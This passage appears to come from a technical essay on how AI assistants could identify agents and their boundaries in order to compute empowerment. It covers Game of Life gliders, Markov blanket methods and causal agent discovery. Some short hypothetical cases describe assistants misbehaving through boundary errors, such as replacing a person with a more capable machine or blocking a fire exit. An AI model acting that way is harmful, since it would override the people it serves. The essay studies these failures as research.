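The cognitive scientist Randall Beer uses the glider as a minimal model of a living thing. He builds on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes keep regenerating the components they depend on and maintain the system's boundary. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer argues that the glider includes the 17 off-cells around its five on-cells, because the on-cells produce the next glider only if all these neighbours are off. He counts the off-cells as the glider's boundary. The 22 cells can take two forms, the wedge and the rocket. Each form has four orientations, and each orientation has a mirror image, which makes 16 configurations.

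This choice affects how many gliders there are. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer gives the chance of finding a glider at any one position as 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷, where p is the probability that each cell is on. The chance is highest when p is 5/22, which gives an average of 1.2 gliders on a 100 by 100 grid. A detector that checked only a 3×3 square, and ignored the 13 off-cells outside it, would report about 35.

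Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, argues for including the off-cells because, if only on-cells counted, a grid with every cell on would contain every pattern at every position at once. *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) objects that such a boundary cannot hold a pattern together or protect it from disruption. In Varela's simulation, by contrast, bonded components form a closed wall.

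Something can be autopoietic in Beer's sense without being an agent. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer finds that blocks and blinkers also meet both conditions. Conor Doherty, in a 1993 discussion in the newsletter The Observer, also took the block's boundary to be its neighbouring cells, but described it as "more like a rock".

### What a glider can do

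Each state of the grid completely determines the next, so an undisturbed glider can do only one thing at each step. Its empowerment can still be computed, because the calculation sets the actuator by intervention, but someone has to specify which cells the intervention may change and which states it may set them to.

Martin Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes a condition. An entity acts if, in the same environment, it could have had more than one next state. Biehl says that a glider can act in this sense. Two gliders show how this depends on the boundary (# marks an on-cell):

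```
 . # .        . # .
 . . #        . # #
 # # #        # . #
```

The two gliders differ in the position of one on-cell, which is in the middle of the bottom row in the left glider and in the centre in the right one. The left glider travels down and to the right, the right one up and to the right. Counting their off-cells, both occupy the same 22 cells, a 5×5 square without its top two corners and the cell below the top-left corner. No other glider has this outline.

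Suppose that every cell outside the 22 is off and that an intervention must leave a glider in place. If the glider is all 22 cells, an intervention can choose between two settings. These lead to different glider states one step later, so empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the glider on the left is only its five on-cells, the 17 off-cells belong to the environment and must stay off. The five cells can then form only the glider already there, so empowerment is 0 bits.

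Allowing interventions that destroy the glider changes the count again. The five cells have 32 on-off settings. Sixteen of these leave at most two cells on, and they all lead to an empty grid, because one or two on-cells always vanish at the next step (Gardner, 1970, *The Game of Life, Part I*). The ten settings with three on-cells lead to six different grids, including a block and a blinker. Each of the five settings with four on-cells leads to a new grid, and so does the complete glider. That makes 13 possible grids, or 3.70 bits, and only one contains a glider.

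| Cells counted as the glider | Settings allowed | Reading one step later | Distinct readings | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | gliders only | the glider's state | 2 | 1 bit |
| 5 | gliders only | the glider's state | 1 | 0 bits |
| 5 | all 32 | the whole grid | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | all 32 | whether there is a glider | 2 | 1 bit |

### What a glider can sense

A glider has no sense organs, so Beer looks at how its surroundings change it. The 24 cells around the 22 can be on or off in 16,777,216 arrangements. Beer tried every arrangement on both forms of the glider, the wedge and the rocket. The wedge survives the next step in 72,440 of them (0.43%) and the rocket in 22,496 (0.13%).

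Beer then grouped the survivable arrangements by the state they produce, which gives four groups for a wedge and two for a rocket. Arrangements in the same group have the same effect on the glider, so its later state cannot reveal which of them occurred. Biehl generalises this into a definition of perception, in which an entity perceives the group its environment belongs to.

No fixed set of cells acts as the sensor. In one of the wedge's groups, 11 of the 24 surrounding cells can take any value without affecting the result, and in other groups different cells are irrelevant. How finely the glider registers its own state is also open. Beer describes three ways of counting its states, and each sets a different ceiling on the empowerment of a glider that senses its own state:

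- If absolute position matters, a grid of 100 by 100 cells allows 160,000 states, or 17.29 bits.
- If only form, orientation and mirror image matter, there are 16 states, or 4 bits.
- If only the form matters, there are two states, or 1 bit. Beer considers this arguably the right count from the glider's own perspective, because a glider has no way of determining its orientation.

Beer points out that the amount of information flowing from the surroundings to the glider also depends on which disturbances are considered. If every survivable arrangement around a wedge is equally likely, the wedge's next state carries 1.74 bits about its surroundings. If lethal arrangements are included, it carries only 0.05 bits, because the wedge is almost always destroyed.

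Empowerment is usually defined with fixed variables A and S, which do not suit a glider because it moves from cell to cell and may exist in one history of the grid but not in another. Biehl adds in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* that the state of the grid does not always determine a unique state for a given glider. For example, a grid can contain a glider at the top left and, at the bottom right, a pattern identical to what that glider will become 17 steps later. We need to know the glider's history to tell which of the two patterns it is.

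### When a later glider is the same glider

Reading a glider's state at a later step requires a persistence condition, a rule for deciding whether it is still the same glider. Beer treats gliders at two consecutive steps as the same if the later one lies entirely within the earlier one's light cone, the set of cells that the earlier glider could have influenced in one step.

After 16 steps, an undisturbed glider occupies none of the 22 cells it started in. Under a rule that required the same cells, the original glider would no longer exist, but under Beer's rule it remains the same glider as it moves across the grid. Gaul makes the same point about organisms, which constantly replace their molecules but keep their organisation, the pattern of processes that produce one another.

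If one cell of a block is switched off, the other three restore it at the next step. Either the same block was wounded and recovered, or it died and a new one took its place. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, count any disruption of the organisation as death. They acknowledge that this depends partly on the observer, and that counting immediate recovery as survival would change which configurations are viable. The choice matters only for patterns that can recover. *Resilient Life* (2020) tested many Game of Life patterns by disturbing them and found that resilience is rare.

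The two rules give different answers for empowerment at longer horizons. Suppose an action damages an agent, which recovers two steps later with its memory and abilities intact. The lenient rule counts everything the agent senses after recovery, while the strict rule excludes it.

Game of Life enthusiasts have devised ways to change a glider's direction, but every technique Beer had examined destroys the glider and, several steps later, creates another with the desired direction. This matters to Beer because the original glider has not maintained its identity, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a glider to arrive at a certain place.

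In one of Beer's simulations, a disturbed glider produces a second one. Their boundaries overlap at first, then the two move apart and persist indefinitely. If two later gliders are both within the original's light cone, Beer's rule counts each as the same glider as the original, even though they are different gliders. Suppose an action determines which of two directions one copy takes but doesn't affect the other. The original's empowerment is 1 bit if the first copy inherits its sensors and 0 bits if the second does.

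Biehl describes a more permissive rule, suggested by Beer, under which an individual survives as long as some self-maintaining organisation continues. A blinker could then turn into a glider and still be the same individual. A blinker that senses its own orientation has at most 1 bit of empowerment, because it has only two orientations, while a glider's 16 configurations allow up to 4 bits. The permissive rule therefore treats the change as a 3-bit rise in the upper limit on the same individual's empowerment, while a strict rule treats it as the blinker's death.

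Maximising empowerment cannot determine which rule is right, for much the same reason that it cannot determine a boundary. If "gone" counts as a possible reading, every successor that a strict rule rejects gives that same reading, while some of them give different readings under a lenient rule. Merging readings never raises the capacity of a channel, so the lenient rule always gives at least as high a score. An assistant that chose a persistence condition by maximising empowerment would favour the most lenient one. It could then raise a person's score by replacing the person with a more capable machine.

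### Why zero empowerment is not the same as death

Guckelsberger and Salge's idea that zero empowerment is a kind of death seems natural for a robot, whose motors and sensors have fixed labels. A glider has no such labels, so the idea also needs rules for where the glider's boundary lies and which patterns are allowed. With the five-cell boundary and only gliders allowed, a glider in an empty grid has 0 bits of empowerment but keeps travelling forever.

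Death also doesn't bring empowerment to zero unless somebody has decided whose sensors count afterwards. Of the 32 settings of the five cells, 31 destroy the glider, leading to 12 different grids. An observer who keeps reading the grid can therefore assign 3.58 bits of empowerment to those lethal settings alone. Similarly, a camera in a pair of glasses keeps recording after the wearer has died. An assistant that treats the camera as the wearer's sensor will still credit the dead wearer with influence over what it shows.

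Beer's analysis can prevent this by adding a dead state, written ∅, which no later disturbance can change. All 31 lethal settings then produce the same reading, ∅, so a choice among them is worth 0 bits. But if the intact glider is also an option, there are two possible readings, ∅ and a living glider, and empowerment is 1 bit. By this measure, a person who can either stand still or step off a cliff has one bit more empowerment than a person who can only stand still.

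Biehl omits the dead state and considers only environments that the entity survives, reasoning that something that no longer exists at the next step cannot have perceived anything. Applying the same restriction to actions would leave standing still as the only option, which would remove the extra bit but also give that person the same score as someone already dead.

Part of the persistence condition is that ∅ is permanent. Beer and colleagues note that a glider can later appear at the centre of a grid that has none there. The cells may then look exactly as they did before the first glider died, and only the rule about identity makes this a different glider.

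Predicting death also requires looking beyond the boundary. Beer and colleagues considered the glider's 22 cells, the 24 around them and an outer ring of 32. There are about 144 quadrillion arrangements of these 78 cells with a glider in the middle, and the glider survives the next step in only 0.13% of them. The outer ring can't influence the glider's present cells within that step, but it matters because a moving glider takes over some of the surrounding cells, and the outer ring helps determine what those cells become.

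Surviving one step also doesn't mean that a glider will survive several. Beer set up each of the 72,440 survivable arrangements around a wedge in an otherwise empty grid and then let the rule run. The glider was still there after two steps in 4,458 cases, and beyond ten steps in 2,241. An assistant that looked one step ahead would count most of the others as safe. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) derived every life a glider can live on small enough grids. This solves the prediction problem for those grids, but it depends on first defining a glider, because that definition determines what counts as a life.

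### Judging a whole history at once

Most methods that pick out objects in such grids examine one step at a time and then have to match the objects across steps. Biehl points out that when two gliders collide and a glider emerges, these methods don't settle whether it is one of the originals or a new one. Methods based on Markov blankets have the same problem.

Biehl's solution is to evaluate patterns that already extend through time. A candidate entity is a set of cells at various steps, together with their values. It qualifies if every part of the pattern makes the rest more probable. To test this, one divides the pattern x into parts x₁ to xₖ and calculates

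log₂ [p(x) / (p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(xₖ))]

The lowest value over all possible divisions is the pattern's complete local integration, and the pattern is an entity if this is above zero. For example, suppose two cells always match and each is on half the time. The pattern "both on" has probability ½, but it would have probability ¼ if the cells were independent, so the value is 1 bit. For independent cells, the value would be zero and the pattern would not be an entity.

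The pattern already specifies which cells belong to the entity at each step, so no separate persistence condition is needed. The later part of the pattern need not resemble the earlier part, so the measure does not rule out a blinker that becomes a glider. In a deterministic grid, though, the probabilities depend on the distribution of starting grids, which someone still has to choose.

Biehl calculated the entities only for very simple systems of two variables, and says that large systems would require substantial approximations. If gliders turn out to be entities by this measure, the measure could settle which of them survive a collision. It would not pick out agents on its own, since Biehl notes that soap bubbles also qualify. Biehl's definitions of action and perception work for any chosen set of entities, including Beer's gliders, but the set has to be chosen first. Biehl also regards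 the pursuit of goals as part of being an agent, but does not define it.

### Individuals in continuous space

Beer's method relies on a grid in which one can list every cell. Beer and colleagues represent the glider's organisation as a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. Each process is the rule acting on one cell and its neighbours, and each link feeds the result of one process into another. In 2024 they wrote that it was unclear what should replace this network in continuous automata such as Lenia, where a pattern has no separate cells to count.

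Gaul studied the problem using a family of automata called Larger than Life, in which each cell responds to a wider neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood grows, the grid approaches continuous space, and the limit is a system called RealLife, which still advances in separate time steps. Gaul replaced the network with a continuous counterpart and could again derive which surroundings an individual survives. The derivation failed for some blinkers because some of their processes produce no part of the next blinker, and no other process in the network produces the central cells of those processes. According to an earlier paper by Gaul, blocks are the only finite patterns of this kind that anyone has proved to exist in the continuous limit.

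Gaul defines an individual as the on-region plus a surrounding band of off-space as wide as the rule reaches in one step, which is one cell in the Game of Life. Gaul also has to choose which shapes belong to the same individual. An undisturbed glider passes through only four of its 16 configurations, so an observer who never saw it disturbed might list just those four and conclude that the glider can sense at most 2 bits about its own state, instead of 4. Gaul therefore adds the rotations and reflections of the shapes seen in empty space.

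That leaves out temporary damage. In one of Gaul's examples, a disturbance adds two on-cells to the edge of a 6×6 block, and both disappear at the next step. Gaul asks whether the altered block is still the same system, and answers that the theory of autopoiesis does not settle this. The people describing the system have to decide, based on what they want the description to do.

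## Finding boundaries in unlabelled data with Markov blankets

Beer and Gaul could study gliders because people had already noticed them. An assistant that reads numbers from unlabelled instruments doesn't start with agents already identified, so its designers would like a program that finds them without help. Markov blankets look promising for this because a program can test whether some variables separate two groups of others without knowing what any variable represents.

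### Friston's soup of particles

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, tried the idea on a simulated soup of 128 particles. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" quantities that vary chaotically. Particles less than one unit apart affect each other. They repel strongly at very short range, and attract each other more weakly if their electrochemical states match. A pull towards the centre keeps the soup together. After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston looked for a boundary in these steps:

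1. Build a table A, the adjacency matrix, with one row and one column for each particle. The entry in row j and column i is 1 if particle i was close enough to influence particle j at some point in the last 256 seconds, and 0 otherwise.
2. Compute B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped. The term A marks the particles that a given particle influences (its children), Aᵀ marks those that influence it (its parents), and AᵀA marks the parents of its children. By Pearl's rule, these together form the blanket.
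3. Find the principal eigenvector of B. This is the list v of 128 numbers that satisfies Bv = λv for the largest possible λ. A high number means that the particle belongs to the most densely connected cluster.
4. Label the eight particles with the highest numbers as internal.
5. Write χ for a list with 1 for each internal particle and 0 for the rest. Any other particle with a non-zero entry in Bχ belongs to the blanket.
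6. Label blanket particles as sensory if external particles influence them, and as active if not.

The term AᵀA puts things in the blanket that have no direct contact with the inside. Suppose a brain and a gust of wind can both move a hand. Someone who sees the hand move and knows that the brain sent no signal can infer that the wind blew. Knowing about the hand therefore links the brain to the wind, and the blanket has to include the wind to break that link.

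In Friston's soup, the procedure classified eight particles as internal, 38 as part of the blanket and 82 as external. The internal particles sat close together with the blanket around them, and the active particles supported the sensory ones. Friston compares this to a cell, whose internal skeleton supports the receptors in its membrane.

Two tests suggest that the group is more than a spatial arrangement. In the first, Friston used the internal particles' electrochemical states to predict how each external particle moved, then repeated the analysis with the external records reversed in time, which destroys any real connection between the two. Five external particles were more predictable than the most predictable one in the reversed records. In the second, Friston stopped the active, sensory or internal particles from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states. The structure fell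 apart within 512 seconds each time, but held together without interference. Doing the same to a group of external particles would have been a useful comparison, because any part of a crowded soup might fall apart when its interactions stop.

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Martin Biehl calls the procedure's choice of eight internal particles arbitrary. Choosing nine would make a particle from the blanket or outside it internal. The procedure also returns exactly one entity at any time, even when a person looking at the soup would see none or several. Friston accepts that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells. He suggests that living things might have the blankets with the lowest entropy, but adds that a petrified stone has low entropy too.

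Biehl's main objection is that the procedure has no persistence condition. If one cluster's connections weaken while another's strengthen, all the internal particles can change at once, and the procedure would still treat the result as the same entity.

For example, suppose seven particles form two separate clumps, one of four and one of three, and the program is set to label four particles as internal. If n particles all influence one another and nothing else, the largest eigenvalue λ for their clump is n² − 1, so the clumps have values of 15 and 8. The principal eigenvector is then zero everywhere outside the larger clump, and the program labels that clump's four particles as internal. If one of them drifts to the other clump, the values swap and the program labels the other clump as internal. Three of the four internal particles are now new, although the three they replaced only lost a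 neighbour. An assistant that was protecting this "agent" would switch to protecting a different one.

### Labels that move with the object

Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas molecules escape from its surface and destroy any pattern of interactions almost immediately. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead removed this restriction by defining the blanket by a role that different matter can fill at different times.

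The program labels every element of a system as environment, boundary or inside at each time step. An element's label can change, but it can't switch directly between environment and inside. For example, a molecule entering a cell has to be part of the boundary on the way in.

The program also looks for a few large-scale variables that summarise the system. Write s for the environment's summary, b for the boundary's and z for the inside's, with a prime for the next time step. In the version that Beck and Ramstead tested,

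(s′, b′, z′) = M(s, b, z) + constant + noise

The matrix M has zeros wherever s would influence z or z would influence s, so the two can influence each other only through b. An instrument's reading at an element depends only on the summary that matches the element's label. For example, the reading at a boundary element depends on b.

The program starts with neither the labels nor the summaries. It begins with a guess at the labels, estimates the summaries from them, and uses the summaries to improve the labels. It repeats the last two steps, adjusting M as it goes. Beck and Ramstead ran this process at least ten times on each data set and kept the run with the highest score. A run scores higher if it fits the data closely and lower if its description is complicated.

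The score matters because blankets are so common. Beck and Ramstead point out that every element has a blanket at every moment, and that letting blankets move enormously increases their number. In their view, a blanket shows only that one could divide the system there. Among the possible divisions, they prefer the one that gives the simplest account of the whole system. They demonstrate the method on four simulated systems.

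One is Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method that uses fixed blankets and the forces between the balls always found one object, centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new program found two common solutions:

- In the more common solution, the object is whichever balls are swinging, on either side, and the environment is the balls at rest. Balls belong to the boundary only briefly, during a collision, so most of the time no ball is in it.
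- In the other solution, the balls at rest are the boundary. A ball swinging on one side is the object, and a ball swinging on the other side is the environment.

Both solutions resemble ways people see the toy, either as one pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. But they put the boundary in different places, and in the more common solution the object is a motion that passes from ball to ball.

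For the burning fuse, the program received fuel, oxygen and temperature readings from 200 places along each of 200 simulated fuses. It labelled the burning zone as the object and the zone's front and back edges as the boundary. In one run, the object disappeared from the labels at about the time the flame went out. Some fits treated the burnt fuse behind the flame as the object, but those scored lower. The program's summary of the object's inside followed the heat released, while its summary of the environment followed the flame's position. Computing the flame's empowerment with position as its sensor, as Salge and Polani did for a person near a laser, would therefore require taking the reading from what the program labels the environment.

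The Lorenz attractor is a set of equations in which a single point circles chaotically around two centres, switching between them at irregular times. The program labelled this point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a system that changes phase. It also shows that the method can report an object and its surroundings when the system contains only one point.

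The last demonstration uses Particle Lenia, a simulation in which scattered particles gather into something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the program used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane with rotating arms, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The membrane received a new label when it grew its arms. Someone watching would probably say that the same membrane had changed shape, so an assistant that used these labels to decide whether an object still existed would record that the membrane had disappeared when it had only grown. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also changed labels repeatedly as they moved.

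Beck and Ramstead say that their current version divides systems sensibly but "cannot be relied upon for prediction". Because M is linear, the program treats nonlinear effects as noise. It also updates the labels independently of s, b and z, so without fresh data they soon become equally likely. This is a serious limitation for an assistant, which has to compare plans before carrying any of them out. The program could locate a person in a recording, but it could not work out how much that person would be able to do if the assistant locked a door.

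### Clusters with a tolerance for leaks

Unsupervised agent discovery is a simpler program with AI safety as its purpose. People readily see agents where there is only a physical connection, and they may overlook agents that have no familiar body, such as a program spread across many computers. The program therefore starts from columns of numbers recorded over time, with no labels, and does the following:

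1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, putting variables together if they share a lot of mutual information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and return to step 2.
5. Sort the variables of each cluster into sensory, active and internal ones, and treat everything else as external.

Write V for the internal variables, P for the sensory ones, A for the active ones and E for the external ones. The test is

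I(V′; E′ | V, P, A) ≤ ε

The program allows a leak of up to ε bits, because an agent with no leaks could not learn or communicate.

The number of agents the method finds can depend on ε. Suppose two simulated agents share a charging point, and each is equally likely to be active or idle at the next step. If they match 60% of the time, given everything the test takes into account, the leak between them is 0.03 bits. They count as two agents if ε is 0.05, but if ε is 0.01 the test fails, N falls and they count as one. A large ε has the opposite drawback, because the starting value of N may pass immediately and split one agent into several.

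In trials on simple simulated machines, the program merged agents that shared resources or interacted in other ways. Its developer had set ε as low as practical, and concluded that a useful boundary lies where an agent can respond effectively to its inputs, even if that boundary leaks more.

Merging two people into one agent would undo protections that depend on counting them separately. Suppose two people who work together have 1 bit of power each, and a robot could transfer one person's bit to the other. Under the rule in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which gives the most weight to people with the least power, the robot's score would fall from 0 to −0.32, so the robot would not make the transfer. If the detector had merged the two into one agent with 2 bits, the score would be 2 before and after the transfer, and the robot would have no reason to refuse.

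The program also counts separate devices as one agent if they behave identically. Its developer's example is solar panels in different places that respond to sunlight in the same way. Their readings rise and fall together, so step 2 puts them in one cluster, which then passes the blanket test. The test can't correct the mistake. If each panel's next state follows exactly from its own present reading, a single panel would also pass, because nothing outside it could add information about that state.

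Two factory workers who always start and stop with the same bell also look identical in the data, because the records contain only "both working" and "both resting". An assistant that treats these as the options of a single agent will compute an empowerment of 1 bit. But if each worker can start or stop independently, the pair has four options, or 2 bits.

Variables that rarely change cause a different kind of error. The program misclassified them unless the recording was very long, and the developer redesigned the simulated machines so that such changes happened more often. In a real building, a fire exit might stay shut for years. Step 1 could discard it as inactive, even though a robot that blocked it would take away an option people badly need.

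As in other statistical methods, an unrecorded common cause can also make separate things look like one, and an agent that changes its habits during the recording can confuse the result. The computation required for the search grows very quickly with the number of variables. The developer argues that an efficient method must exist because people pick out agents well, but doesn't present the program as ready for real data.

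### An agent that moves

In every trial of unsupervised agent discovery, an agent consisted of the same variables throughout. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), published by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, presents Sam Eisenstat's argument against this assumption.

Eisenstat's argument concerns models in which each variable describes one small place at one moment. A Markov blanket in such a model is a fixed set of variables. Suppose a person turns left at a junction if the light is green and right if it is red, and is equally likely to end up on either side. A blanket around the left side has nobody in it half the time. A blanket around both sides always contains the person but also an empty stretch of pavement, so no fixed set contains only the person in both cases.

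This difficulty arises when an agent's path depends on what it encounters, as it does for almost everything people call an agent, but not when the agent stands still or moves along a predictable path. Watching which way the person goes doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability model before any values are known. Once every value is known, any set of variables satisfies the condition, since there is nothing left to learn. One could build a model with a variable for "the person, wherever they are", but defining that variable requires having already found the person.

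Demski later marked the post as no longer endorsed, pointing to a comment by another researcher, John Wentworth. Wentworth argued that a blanket can be any variable that separates two others, including one computed from many places at once. One example is "the temperature at the surface of the person's skin", which tracks the skin whichever side of the street the person walks down. According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, three other researchers had also disagreed strongly with the criticism. Even while making it, Demski saw no fundamental reason why a suitable mathematical definition could not exist.

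Andrew Critch had already proposed a definition with the necessary flexibility in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He uses functions that take the complete state of the world, W, and return the inside V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. Together, V, A, P and E must account for all of W without counting anything twice. A function can return the state of whichever pavement the person is on, left or right, so the blanket can depend on the state of the world.

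The labels in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* are similarly flexible because the program works them out separately for each run. For example, a flame can be halfway along the fuse in one run and already out in another.

Critch's definition also requires the system to make decisions that keep it going. A decision rule r gives the probabilities of the next inside and active boundary from the system's own present state, ignoring the environment:

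r(V′, A′ | V, A, P)

Critch measures a rule's error in describing the system as its distance from the true probabilities, which do depend on the environment. One distance Critch suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much worse the rule predicts than the true probabilities would. With this measure, the average error of the best possible rule equals the infiltration, Critch's measure of inward leaks. If a remote-controlled frame around a person's arm lifts or lowers it at random, and nothing in the person or on their skin indicates which is coming, the best rule has an error of 1 bit at each step. A living system survives as long as some rule of this kind keeps describing it well.

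The definition allows for boundaries that open by choice. Critch describes two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Information and matter cross both boundaries, but neither organism violates the other's as long as the exchange follows each one's decision rule. An assistant that only minimised leaks would prevent this exchange and discourage conversation and surgery.

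Critch's functions answer the objection that a blanket can't follow an agent. Three parts of the problem remain.

The blanket has to include the agent's location. Suppose a person turned left and remembers doing so. The right-hand pavement, which is outside the person, is empty because they turned left. Someone who knows only the person's skin temperature can still learn one bit about the person's memory by looking at the street. If the blanket also includes the person's location, looking at the street no longer provides that extra bit.

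Somebody also has to find the functions. With ten cells that can each be on or off, there are 59,049 ways to label every cell as inside, boundary or outside. If the labelling can differ for each of the 1,024 states of the cells, there are 59,049 to the power of 1,024 possibilities. Wentworth accepted that a setup lacks something if it doesn't specify where the agent is. Demski replied that one can know that skin temperature and the light falling on the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. That seems right, but although the designer no longer needs to know the agent's location in advance, they do need a rule that will find it in any situation.

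The third difficulty affects empowerment directly. Setting an agent's action by intervention is straightforward when the action is one variable in a causal model. But "the direction of the person's next step" summarises the states of many muscles and nerves, and different arrangements of them can give the same direction with different consequences. For example, the person could step left calmly or fall to the left. Before a program can set the direction, someone has to specify which physical changes count as setting it.

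### A blanket in a model and a boundary in the world

Even a program that solved these problems would find a blanket in its own model of the data. Bruineberg and colleagues use a burglar alarm to explain the difference between such a blanket and a physical boundary. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in the house that sets off the alarm, and a power surge can also set it off.

In this model, the blanket of the movement consists of its two causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the alarm's other cause (the power surge). These are the right things to know about when working out whether anything moved, but the power surge is not part of the movement's physical edge. If the modeller leaves out power surges because they are rare, the blanket shrinks from four variables to three, although nothing in the house has changed.

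Bruineberg and colleagues use "Pearl blankets" for features of a scientist's model and "Friston blankets" for what are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its surroundings. They compare the distinction to that between a map and the territory. They consider both kinds worth studying, but say that success with the first is no evidence for the second. Concluding that an organism ends at its blanket requires extra assumptions about how the model relates to the world, and the conclusion then depends mostly on those assumptions.

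Beck and Ramstead largely accept this for their own labels. They say a good label makes observations easier to predict and compress, and they don't claim it identifies something metaphysically special. By that standard, both solutions for Newton's cradle can be good descriptions.

One published commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article argues that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that relying on further assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to regard boundaries as mere tools. This is plausible for biology, where a researcher can study a cell and the whole animal separately. It is less satisfactory for an assistant that acts on the result, because a cell, a person and a family might all have real boundaries, and the assistant still has to decide which of them to empower. If a surgeon removes a tumour, for example, the tumour's cells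 lose everything they could do, while the patient gains years of options.

### From a blanket to an empowerment calculation

As in the three-cell room, even a perfect blanket would not determine the agent's possible actions, the resolution of its sensors or the horizon. The three procedures differ in how much they supply beyond the blanket.

| Needed for empowerment | Friston's procedure | Dynamic blanket detection | Unsupervised agent discovery |
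|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts act and which sense | active and sensory particles | boundary elements, not divided further | active and sensory variables |
| What counts as the same agent later | nothing | labels, which may change when the object changes form | the same variables throughout |
| Whether it is an agent at all | a densely connected group qualifies | a flame qualifies | a group of solar panels qualifies |

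Dynamic blanket detection follows moving objects best, but it does not determine which boundary elements are actuators and which are sensors. Beck and Ramstead note that the blanket's statistics are symmetrical, describing both how the object responds to the environment and how the environment responds to the object. A designer who wanted to compute the flame's empowerment would still have to decide whether the flame or its environment is the agent.

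All three procedures also work from what happened, whereas empowerment depends on what the agent could make happen. The two can differ most when an agent controls something very well. Suppose a person keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees by turning a heater on whenever it is cold outside and off whenever it is mild. The recorded temperature never changes, so it shares no information with the heater, and unsupervised agent discovery would discard it at the first step. But on any given day the person could make the room 10 degrees warmer or colder by using the switch differently, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment. To discover that from outside, a program would have to intervene, for instance by taking over the switch for a day, and observe the result.

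## Finding agents by intervening on their surroundings

A person and a thermostat that each keep a room at 20 degrees leave identical records. An experimenter could tell them apart by rewiring the heater so that it cools the room. Once the person notices, they start using the switch the other way round, while the thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold and makes it colder.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm is an agent if it would change its prices on learning that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

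Whether a system passes the test depends on whether it includes the process that created it. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, a program trained by reinforcement learning usually stops adapting when training ends, so the finished program generally fails the test even though the training process passes it.

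### A mouse on ice

In one of their examples, a mouse in the middle of a row of three cells chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. X is where it ends up. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not.

Each of these variables has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing. An experimenter changes a mechanism by altering the ice or the cheese for many trials, so the mouse has time to learn. Pushing the mouse left in a single trial changes D but not its mechanism, and the mouse has no chance to adapt.

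Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so an experienced mouse goes right. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and record which mechanisms respond. If the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and the mouse switches to going left. It also switches if the ice gets so slippery that it slips three times out of four. The mouse's rule therefore responds to both the cheese and the ice.
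2. Check whether each response remains when the variable whose mechanism changed no longer affects anything else. For the ice, the experimenter hands out cheese at random wherever the mouse is. Its position then makes no difference, and it stops adapting to the ice. The response to the cheese passes this check automatically, because nothing in the model depends on U.
3. Check whether the response disappears when the responding variable no longer affects anything. The experimenter carries the mouse to a random cell whichever way it tries to go. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is, so this response passes too.
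4. If a response passes both checks, label the responding variable a decision and the other variable a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent.

D is therefore a decision and U is a utility. X, the mouse's position, is neither, because the mouse cares about it only as a way of getting cheese.

### What the experimenter must already have

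Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the right decisions and utilities, and assigns them to the right agents, under several assumptions. Agents must always choose the best available option, which requires them to know about each change. When two options are equally good, agents must choose between them in a fixed order. Otherwise, a mouse that happened to change direction during step 2 would seem to be responding to the ice. Only decisions may have mechanisms that respond in the way steps 2 and 3 test for. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

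The remaining assumption is that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate connected group. This fails when an assistant fully adopts a person's goals. In one of the paper's examples, a robot watches a person to learn what they want and then helps them get it. Because the two share one utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent and so cannot distinguish the robot from the person. In the three-cell room, a boundary around both person and robot left the robot unable to rank its plans.

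The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose a shopkeeper's decision to give refunds directly benefits only the customers and raises the shopkeeper's profit only because customers who know the refund policy buy more. Kenton and colleagues found that their procedure labels decisions of this kind as chance events.

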